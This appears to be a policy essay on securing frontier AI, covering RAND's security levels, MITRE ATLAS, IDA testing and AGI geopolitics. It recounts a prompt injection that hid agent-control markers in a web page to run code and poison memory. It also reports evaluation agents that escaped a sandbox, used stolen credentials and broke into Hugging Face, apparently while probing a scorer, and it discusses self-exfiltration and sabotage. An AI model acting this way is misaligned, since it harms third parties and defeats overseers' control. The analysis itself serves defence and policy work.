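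Suppose that the developer already meets SL3. Its staff can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, it has a program for detecting disloyal insiders, outside specialists regularly try to break in, and two independent layers of security protect the weights. The SL4 benchmark adds, among other things:

- isolated storage for the weights, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave
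- confidential computing, which uses features of the processor to protect the weights even while the model is running
- vetting of investors and other people with influence over the company
- occasional integrity tests for employees
- a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies and has the authority to refuse compromises
- four independent layers of security instead of two

At the most critical points, the developer also relies on hardware instead of software, for example to limit outgoing data. Frontier models take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second (again an invented figure), stealing a one-terabyte model takes more than eleven days, even if the attacker has taken over every computer behind the limit. That gives the staff time to notice. The limit would not protect the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize, and this is one reason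 RAND concentrated on weights.

If the foreign government regards this model as one of its few top targets, the attacker is in OC5 and the developer needs SL5. Except when serving users, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security and protected as strongly as top-secret intelligence. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

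The developer can complete this exercise without asking why the theft would matter, and RAND says explicitly that the levels do not determine how much security a given model needs. I think this is a large part of the levels' appeal to officials, who have long protected secrets from spies and can follow the reasoning without any view on alignment. But safety researchers were originally worried about how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands, and somebody still has to assess that before choosing a level.

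### Turning the levels into rules

By 2025, several developers' security policies cited RAND's report, though they also cited other standards and set different thresholds for action. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) asked what would make developers adopt strong protections. They doubted that the market would, because a company that slows down to improve its security may lose ground to rivals that don't.

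The team, also at RAND, studied how the United States enforces security at chemical plants, power companies, nuclear reactors and health care providers. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and used the security levels to steer the discussion toward the protections that laboratories found hardest to put in place.

Mitch and colleagues came up with four options. Congress could pass a law that sets security standards for developers of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties. Federal agencies could buy only from developers that meet certain standards. The industry could certify its own members. Or companies and government could cooperate voluntarily on a few tasks, such as sharing intelligence about threats. Mitch and colleagues rated the law highest for security and compliance but also as the heaviest burden on companies. They rated voluntary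 cooperation lowest for security and compliance but as the lightest burden.

RAND's researchers did not choose between strict and lighter rules. They wrote that strict rules may be justified if officials believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter rules may be enough if officials don't. Officials would therefore have to answer the question that the security levels leave open. Open Philanthropy was among the donors who funded the study.

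### A draft standard for SL5

The most ambitious attempt to put the top level into practice is the SL5 Task Force, which was formed outside RAND. It began work in March 2025 and brings together security staff from AI laboratories, former and current government specialists, and data center operators. Its stated motive is still AI safety. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a safe future requires strong security and containment of frontier AI.

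Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the task force's first draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026 and posted online in May. They want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and a system for vetting staff.

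The task force wrote its SL5 protections as an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organizations already use, so that readers see only what SL5 adds or changes. RAND had described attackers and protections in terms a security official would understand. The task force built on that work by putting the protections into a format a compliance office can use.

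In the draft design, the whole research network has no connection to the outside. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and signed code may run in these enclaves, and physical limits on outgoing data are supposed to prevent theft even if every other defense fails. Anything too large for those limits has to be moved on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites, which some developers may want to do.

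RAND assumed in 2024 that a frontier model usually has to be online for customers, which makes it hard to isolate. The task force's draft is intended for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a laboratory would get more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet. Besides the weights, the draft covers research code and the data going into and out of the models, and it is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

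Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt an AI system. They are also unsure whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites from a capable state.

### From weights to ideas

A thief could steal the methods for building an AI model instead of the model itself. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, split RAND's levels into separate scales for weights and for algorithmic secrets. RAND did something similar in July 2026 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which cites Dean's forecast but does not follow its attempt to quantify the damage from a theft.

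Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, from a new architecture to a method for cleaning training data. From 2012 to 2023, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance by half about every eight months. A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately. Applying a stolen insight takes computers, data and engineers, but the insight can improve every model the thief builds afterward.

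Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and the nine categories of attack, and identified 44 attack vectors after consulting 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Six of the vectors are new, mostly because people can give away an idea by talking about it or leaving it on a screen. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees.

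Each of the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) builds on the weight protections of the same number, but a developer may reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. At ISL2, staff informally limit what they share to the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and ISL4 uses encryption to separate them. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on the protected insights happens at approved sites, travel is restricted, and staff may have to live on site.

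The team takes no position on which insights should be protected, or whether it is better to share many of them. The levels describe what an organization would probably need to do if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker.

### What level do leading developers meet now?

Public estimates put leading developers at about SL2 or SL3. Thiergart's personal view in May 2025 was that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought the most advanced might be doing some of SL4 and that others were much further behind. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most of them at SL2 to SL3. A more recent newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3.

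If that is right, leading developers are one level short of stopping an ordinary operation by a capable intelligence service, and two levels short of stopping a top-priority one. Nevo reaches a similar conclusion about the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

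I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, since none of these estimates comes from a published audit and all come from people who think security needs to improve. Describing a company as "broadly" at a level is also a bit odd, because RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A company could meet nearly all of SL3 and still have its model stolen because someone left a spare copy on a poorly protected server.

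*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorized group of users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company announced a limited release. The group used access that belonged to an outside contractor. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but outside suppliers are one of RAND's nine categories of attack, and SL3 requires their security to match the developer's own.

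### Do the ratings mean anything?

The scores and benchmarks rest on expert judgment. RAND found that the experts' views were much closer on OC1 to OC3 than on the more capable attackers in OC4 and OC5. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so some scores may depend on a few opinions.

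Experts' advice can depend on their background. In the study of algorithmic insights, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray electronic signals, were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential. A reader without a security clearance has no good way to tell whether the intelligence experts know about attacks that the others don't or are used to working where cost matters less.

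RAND replies that the scores are more likely to be too low than too high. Many of the national security experts told the team that most well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so anyone who relied only on published cases would underestimate what states can do. This seems plausible to me, but it also means that the strongest evidence is secret. RAND calls the benchmarks a starting point that will need correction, not a complete standard or a basis for certifying companies. I think they are good enough to show a developer that it has forgotten about its suppliers, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer who meets every SL4 benchmark would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

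Some experts doubted the idea of SL5, telling RAND that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. Others thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop everyone. RAND worded SL5 cautiously and left the dispute open. Thiergart makes a more practical argument, that laboratories can make an attack far more expensive even if they don't fully succeed. That is a good reason to improve security, but it is a weaker claim than saying the model is safe from theft.

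### Security against speed

Strong security would slow developers down, and RAND's experts disagreed about how much slowdown to accept. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company reduces the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting the flow of data out of systems that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful, and others thought it both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

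RAND proposes restricting what people can do with the weights more than how many people can use them. With a well-designed interface, a researcher can run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights. This should help a lot to protect weights, but it does less to protect insights, because a researcher has to understand an idea to work on it.

Thiergart raised other practical problems in her talk. She said that a very high share of the laboratories' technical staff are not American citizens, that government security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that few engineers want to move to a data center in the desert. She also warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of American government programs would reduce productivity too much. That is a problem for RAND's later report, which makes compartmentalization the central defense for insights. Brass-Gershovich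 and colleagues accept that the drawbacks are large, and report that their experts disagreed mainly about whether the benefits justified them.

Nevo replies that the country should build the tools for SL5 now without necessarily using them. He proposes research on secure hardware, better staff screening, small pilot facilities and eventually government-owned data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. He argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. He also thinks the government has to pay for much of this, because companies bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state hid a weakness in a model for use in a future war, it would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

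I find this persuasive for research and pilot projects, but less so for a laboratory that has to design its buildings and choose its chips years in advance, as the SL5 draft requires. Those choices cost money and take up attention even if nobody ever switches on SL5. The timing is also a problem, because a laboratory would most need SL5 when its models are about to automate AI research, which is probably also when it would be most afraid of falling behind.

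### Guarding a model that may itself be the threat

The five levels do not make a model behave well. A developer could keep its weights perfectly secure and still have a model that deceives its users, or sell access to customers who misuse it. RAND stated at the outset that its 2024 report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not misuse through the developer's own service. The levels also do not limit what a developer does with a model that only it can access.

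Security measures against theft could also help with loss of control. To escape, a model would have to get its weights out of the laboratory, as a thief would, so isolated networks and limits on outgoing data would hinder both. Thiergart therefore wants laboratories to treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because a disloyal employee usually can't match an AI system's speed and scale, and a laboratory that has automated its research depends on the system it is guarding against more than a company depends on any one employee.

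The SL5 draft's list of threats includes AI systems that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defenses against states overlap substantially with defenses against such systems. This version contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, but they expect to address the problem more directly in later ones. An isolated network, for instance, would do little to stop a model that stays where it is and secretly falsifies the results of safety experiments. Thiergart doesn't think anyone can contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment could allow time to find a better solution.

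## What do MITRE's threat catalogue and IDA's testing work add?

RAND's security levels help a developer decide how strong its defenses should be. The people who run those defenses also need to know what attackers do, so they can recognize an attack in progress. MITRE catalogues attackers' methods in ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, which is free and public. IDA studies how the Pentagon can find out whether an AI system is good enough to use in the field.

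MITRE came to AI from cybersecurity and IDA from weapons testing, and neither started out worried about a model escaping its operators' control. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into another company's systems. That incident is hard to describe using MITRE's catalogue, which covers people attacking AI.

### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

ATLAS is based on ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing account names and passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as secretly recording what someone types. With agreed names for tactics and techniques, a bank that has been attacked can tell other banks what to look for.

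MITRE, Microsoft and other partners adapted this format for machine learning in 2020, in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website the following June with 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. According to a guide from BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, ATLAS copies ATT&CK's numbering, so a security team that knows one can start using the other almost immediately.

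Two tactics in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* have no counterpart in ATT&CK. "AI model access" covers how much of a model an attacker can reach, from its full internals to the question box any customer can use. "AI attack staging" means preparing an attack for a particular model, for instance by training a substitute model to practice on.

An older case study, which the database PromptRiskDB reproduces, shows both. A red team, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, targeted a Microsoft Azure service. The team used the target model and its data to craft inputs that would fool the model, checked through an exposed interface that the inputs worked, and then repeated the attack on the live system.

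ATLAS has grown much faster in the past year. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, and MITRE (2026) listed 101 techniques in its May release. By August, EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organization, counted 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques), 57 case studies and 35 mitigations, or recommended defenses.

Much of the catalogue's growth concerns AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks such as running programs or sending email with little supervision. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, contributed the first 14 entries on them. MITRE added a tactic for moving from one system to another in October 2025 and noted that agents make good targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user.

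Each technique also has a maturity rating. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. The ratings help a team with little time decide which techniques to address first.

### How an attack becomes a set of entries

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. On February 9, 2026, MITRE (2026) published a short investigation of four attacks on it, the latest of which had become public six days earlier.

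In that latest case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The hidden text imitated the special markers that control the agent, and when OpenClaw read the page, the model ran a program without the user's approval. The program then planted the researchers' instructions where OpenClaw would read them again in later sessions. After that, the researchers could send the agent new commands from a remote server.

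MITRE's analysts turned this story into catalogue entries by splitting it into steps and matching each step with a tactic and a technique. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is classed as "indirect prompt injection", under the tactic of execution. Corrupting what the agent remembers is "context poisoning", under persistence, which covers ways of keeping access. The full case record has 18 steps and 17 techniques, according to PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*.

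To defend against prompt injection, the analysts recommend guardrails and limits on the tools an agent may use when it handles untrusted data. For context poisoning, they also recommend logging activity, protecting the agent's memory, and separating the part that reads web pages from the part that can take powerful actions. OpenClaw stored everything together, so a sentence from a random website had the same standing in its memory as a command from its owner.

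Across the four cases, MITRE identified seven new techniques. It had no defense yet for three of the techniques in its table, including escaping from a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program) and changing an agent's own settings to turn off its security features.

Researchers rather than criminals carried out or demonstrated the attacks in all four of MITRE's summaries. In one, they published a booby-trapped add-on for OpenClaw and exploited a weakness in the download site to make the add-on look trustworthy. It passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. Publishing such cases early gives defenders time to prepare, but it also means the catalogue partly reflects what researchers chose to try. MITRE suggests using an attack's maturity rating as a rough guide to its likelihood. That is reasonable for sorting a long list, but a "realized" rating may rest on a single case.

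### Who uses ATLAS, and who supports it

Security teams use ATLAS mainly to think through what could go wrong with an AI system before they deploy it. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. Thoughtworks still rates ATLAS as something to assess and stops short of recommending that teams adopt it. Luxembourg's computer incident response center, CIRCL, includes ATLAS techniques in the data for MISP, a platform for sharing information about threats.

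AI laboratories have adopted MITRE's vocabulary too. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic used ATT&CK's techniques to classify a year of attacks in which people misused AI. Some of their results appeared in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Banks and government security offices can compare misuse described this way with their own records.

The companies behind ATLAS are quite unlike RAND's AI donors. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 members of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, among them Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, Siemens and Verizon. The members' project with MITRE added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. These companies mostly use AI in their own businesses or sell security to others that do. They therefore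 have good reason to care about someone hijacking a customer-service agent, but less immediate reason to pay for research on whether a frontier model might deceive its developer.

MITRE also runs an AI Incident Sharing Database, to which organizations can report attacks. Companies often hesitate to admit publicly that they were attacked, and a neutral party can collect reports that competitors would not send to one another. MITRE's newsletter *August 2026* (2026) describes a similar scheme that MITRE runs for cryptocurrency crime, in which vetted partners can warn one another while keeping control of their data. MITRE argues that operating FFRDCs makes it an objective and independent third party for such work. This seems a fair use of its position, although voluntary reports will miss the incidents that companies least want to discuss.

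MITRE's AI work for government extends beyond ATLAS. NIST is funding two AI centers with MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. MITRE also works on AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system will behave as its users need. Its chief executive, Mark Peters, said in a newsletter that independent testing and evaluation "are what enable adoption at scale". Agencies that want to use AI will welcome this argument, and it may well lead to more testing than a warning about catastrophe would. But safety researchers want tests partly so that developers will hold back dangerous systems, and a tester who promises to enable adoption may find it harder to recommend holding one back.

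MITRE's own researchers have also warned against relying too much on catalogues. A case study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* found that a security team can appear to cover a high share of ATT&CK's techniques while having serious gaps in detecting them. A technique can often take many forms, and a team can count it as covered if it detects only one. Coverage of ATLAS's techniques can presumably mislead in the same way.

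### When the attacker is the developer's own model

The July 2026 incident began while OpenAI was testing models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether AI agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. According to the security company Deepwatch, the models escaped OpenAI's sandbox through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

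Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* counts roughly 17,600 recorded actions over about four and a half days. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

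The Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, calls this the first publicly documented case of a fully autonomous break-in to an outside company's live systems. People started the evaluation and gave the agents the task of exploiting software, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The agents mostly used familiar methods. Like human hackers, they exploited unknown software flaws and collected credentials that were still valid. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the novelty was the operator's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes". Two security vendors, Deepwatch and VectorCertain, each matched the attack with entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS.

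The table below compares parts of the incident with the tactics in ATLAS version 5.1 and the entries from the OpenClaw investigation.

| Part of the incident | Closest place in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Agents escape from the test environment | "Escape to host", under privilege escalation |
| Agents collect and use valid credentials | Credential access |
| Agents organize an attack among themselves | No close match; "command and control" covers an attacker directing systems it has compromised |
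| Agents go beyond what their operator authorized | None, though limits on an agent's permissions appear among the defenses |
| The operator misses the warning signs | None, though logging appears among the defenses |

All 16 tactic descriptions in version 5.1 open with "The adversary is", and most treat the AI system as the target. In July, however, an AI system carried out an attack that its owner had not wanted. Deepwatch dealt with this by entering the model as the "intrusion set", a term that normally refers to the activity of a single hacking group. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 971 pieces of software and 182 groups in ATT&CK as of October. The two have separate entries, but OpenAI's agents were software that behaved like a group.

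This may not matter much for Hugging Face. A company under attack has to find the intruder, close the hole and change its passwords, whether the intruder is a person or a model, and the catalogue serves it well enough. The one exception is guardrails, which are among the defenses MITRE recommends most often for agents. According to SANS, the training organization that runs the Internet Storm Center, leading AI models refused to help Hugging Face's team reconstruct the attack because their guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

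To prevent a repeat, OpenAI needs a different kind of record, one that explains what the agents' instructions allowed, what in their training or scoring led them further, how they got in touch with one another, and why nobody stopped them sooner. Even a complete list of the agents' moves would leave most of this out. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behavior. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames governance.

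Some failures involve no adversary. The security firm Mandiant described a company's accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive requests in under an hour, and disrupted the company's transactions (Help Net Security, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, 2026). ATLAS's "impact" tactic covers this sort of damage only when an attacker causes it.

MITRE could reasonably leave such cases to someone else. A catalogue of attacks is useful because it is narrow, and entries on management failures would do little to help an analyst monitoring a network. But an official who learns about AI risk mainly from ATLAS will think of AI as something that enemies attack or hijack. Loss of control would look like a strange exception, though many safety researchers consider it their main worry.

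MITRE itself seems to have said little about the case. Neither its August newsletter nor the recent posts that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense listed in November mention the incident, though MITRE may have added it to one of ATLAS's monthly updates without announcing it. The silence is still surprising because Cunningham and Dotter had described the rapid reports as a way to investigate major AI events quickly, and the OpenClaw report took only days.

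Other organizations have started to fill the gap. By December NIST had published a playbook on rogue AI agents, though Parnes (2026) complained in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims exposed. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, had already treated loss of control as a problem of "indications and warning" in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Intelligence agencies use that phrase for watching for signs that an attack or crisis is coming. This approach suits a misbehaving model better than a catalogue of attacks does, because analysts can look for signs of trouble without first deciding who the enemy is.

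### How IDA helps test military AI

IDA's public work on AI is mostly about test and evaluation, which is how the Pentagon checks whether a system does what it should. Its visible client is the Pentagon's developmental testing office, which belongs to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still building a system. Operational testing comes later, when troops use the system under realistic conditions.

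The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging. Part of the difficulty is the number of tests required. Suppose that target-recognition software fails once in 1,000 uses. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5 percent only after about 3,000 tests. A tester who wants to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. For a rate of one in 100,000, the number rises to about 300,000.

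Even then, the result holds only if the tests resemble real use. An enemy can disguise its vehicles in ways that nobody tried on the test range, and a software update may change the system's behavior enough that testing has to start again. AI testers therefore try to collect evidence throughout a system's life instead of relying on one final test.

IDA and MITRE work on this together. In a webinar, Jordan, Sparrow and colleagues, three of them from IDA and two from MITRE, explained how programs can use the testing office's guidance and tools, and discussed updates to the guidance. The office published its main public handbook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, in February 2025.

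MITRE's *Future State of T&E of AI* (2022), a set of slides prepared for the same office, had already identified the gaps three years earlier. The slides warned that a shortage of training data limited how thoroughly anyone could evaluate AI, and that places to build and test it were often unavailable when and where people needed them. They also said that the Pentagon did not yet treat testing policy for AI as urgent, although "the tide is turning".

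IDA has also worked on the ideas behind testing. In 2021 its researcher D. M. Tate wrote a paper on trust, trustworthiness and assurance in AI and autonomous systems. Trust, in the usual sense, is a user's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Assurance supplies the evidence that should make trust match trustworthiness. A mismatch is dangerous in combat, because a soldier may rely on a bad system or switch off a good one. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, cites Tate's paper in its introduction.

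This work overlaps with AI safety more in its methods than in its concerns. Researchers in both fields want to know how a system will behave in untested situations. But military testers usually start with a particular system and a list of requirements. A frontier model has no such list, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. That would undermine the statistics above, because the tests would no longer be a fair sample of real use.

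Defense testers may have something more practical to offer after the Hugging Face incident, in which the test itself caused the harm. Military ranges have long run dangerous tests, with a safety officer who can destroy a missile that flies off course. An AI laboratory needs a similar officer to watch each test, with the authority to stop it if an agent leaves its sandbox.

### Little published, or little done?

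IDA has published little on frontier AI risk. Its public AI work deals with whether military systems perform reliably and whether their users should trust them, and barely covers loss of control or models that deceive their developers. It has published nothing on these subjects comparable to RAND's reports on security levels.

That is weak evidence about what IDA does. Most of its work is for sponsors, including the National Security Agency, who decide what may be published. Even the Pentagon's testing guidebook carries a statement approving it for public release. If IDA had done a study for an intelligence agency on how to contain a rogue model, outsiders would probably not know.

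Assuming that such studies exist would be just as wrong, because IDA's defense work needs a sponsor's approval and IDA has no donor-funded AI center like RAND's to take up a subject on its own initiative. Secret work could still inform the agency that paid for it, but it would not help AI laboratories or safety researchers, who could not read it, correct it or learn that officials had taken up their concerns.

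## How does RAND present AGI to security officials, and what does that wording leave out?

MITRE's catalogue and IDA's testing work both start from particular AI systems, so they offer little help to an official who wants to know how AGI might affect the balance of power between countries. RAND took up that subject in December 2023 with an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the initiative's leaders, Mitre and Predd, write that its one key question is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges.

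Jim Mitre, who has no connection with the MITRE organization, then ran RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. He had spent more than a decade in the Defense Department, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. In February 2025 he and Joel Predd published a paper on five hard problems that AGI would create for national security. A month later he presented them to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) and suggested using them to judge the next National Defense Strategy.

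### From safety concerns to security problems

Mitre told the senators that AGI was plausible and would be important enough to plan for, but he did not predict when it would arrive. He then asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million first-rate programmers. All five of his problems closely resemble problems studied in AI safety research.

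| Problem | Related concern in AI safety research | Mitre's version for the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Whoever first controls far superior AI could gain lasting power over everyone else | A country gets a cyber weapon that leaves its enemy unable to strike back |
| Systemic shifts in power | AI could change who holds economic and political power, and leave most people with little | Countries that adopt AGI well overtake those that don't |
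| Nonexperts who can build weapons of mass destruction | A model could help someone make a pathogen or malware | AGI acts as a "malicious mentor" that explains the steps |
| Artificial entities with agency | A misaligned system could escape control and resist shutdown | AGI becomes an independent actor on the global stage |
| Instability | Developers in a race may neglect safety | Countries in a race may start a war out of fear or misjudgment |

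RAND's wording stays closest to that of safety researchers on the risk from nonexperts. Safety researchers and security officials both worry that AI could teach a terrorist to build a weapon. MITRE added the usual caution that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building one.

Mitre's account of the fourth problem also stayed fairly close to what safety researchers argue. They say that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Mitre gave the senators a short version of this argument and cited earlier Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who works on safety. That citation makes it unusually easy to trace the idea from a safety researcher to a defense subcommittee. But Mitre did not discuss why training might produce such a system or how anyone would detect one, which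 is what much alignment research is about.

The other three changed more. Mitre treats the winner of a race to far more powerful AI as a country, whereas in safety research it could be a company, a small group of people or the AI itself. His phrase "splendid first cyber strike" adapts an old term from nuclear strategy, so a Pentagon reader would recognize the idea.

In describing instability, Mitre kept the idea of a race but gave the harm as war instead of careless development. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) returned to careless development in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In his chapter, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

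Mitre did not rank the five problems, so readers could choose among them. The Washington Times (2025) began its report on the hearing with "wonder weapons" in cyberspace. A reader who stopped there would have thought AGI was mainly a weapon that might suddenly appear, and might well have concluded that the United States should get it first.

### Why solving one problem can worsen another

Mitre wanted officials to consider all five problems together. In June 2025 he gave a talk under the same title to the Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a program that supports military commands. According to SMA's summary (2025), he stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse.

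Mitre gave two examples in an interview with RAND. Some people want a crash program to reach AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. That makes sense if the main aim is to keep the United States ahead, but it might spur China to race too and so increase instability. Others want a moratorium until developers are certain they can control the technology. He accepted that this would deal with a rogue AI, but said that China or another country might then pull ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

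The two examples differ because a crash program is likely to alarm China however the United States carries it out, while a moratorium lets China pull ahead only if China keeps going. If both countries stopped and could check that the other had stopped, they would reduce all at once the dangers of a rogue AI, a wonder weapon and an arms race. Such an agreement may be impossible, but that depends on verification and trust, which Mitre's example doesn't discuss.

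Mitre's recommendations also conflict with each other. In his spoken testimony, he urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to plan for loss of control. By his own reasoning, an American search for a wonder weapon could make China more afraid. He might answer that a government has to understand a weapon to defend against it. His five problems help an official notice such a conflict, but they don't help the official decide how much instability is worth accepting to reduce the risk of a rogue AI.

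### The AGI Rideout strategy

RAND has since argued more directly against an all-out race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns about the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this and thinks it is losing has a reason to attack before it is too late.

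Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for any course the transition to AGI might take by making its AI industry harder to disrupt, developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, and keeping its long-term options open. They say this is not a strategy for winning the race or for slowing it down.

The name comes from the Cold War idea of a nuclear force that can survive a surprise attack. On a podcast from RAND (2026), Mueller compared the AGI transition to the years from the 1950s to the late 1960s, when both superpowers acquired such forces. He and Frelinger also compare the AI race to shooting the rapids, because the crew has to survive the trip and can't see far ahead.

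The river image relies on Mueller's large assumption that governments have only a limited ability to influence how fast AI advances. If he is right, there is little point in asking for a slowdown. But a few companies with enormous data centers build frontier AI, and a government can regulate them more easily than it can control a river. Frelinger calls time "an asset", so it is slightly odd that the strategy doesn't try to gain more of it before AGI arrives.

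The strategy also works better if AI develops gradually enough for a country that falls behind to catch up. But Mueller's description of AGI includes systems that can do much of the work of improving themselves, with little human help. People who expect one country to gain a runaway lead think this kind of self-improvement would produce it.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr gives reasons to doubt that one country would gain a runaway lead. He expects superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientific discoveries would still need testing and new products would still need factories. If so, no single moment would let one country dominate its rival.

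In the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon makes the related argument that a country defending its nuclear weapons can use decoys, keep systems off networks and act unpredictably, while an attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike in the real world. But Mueller's chapter cautions that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if the strike would never have worked.

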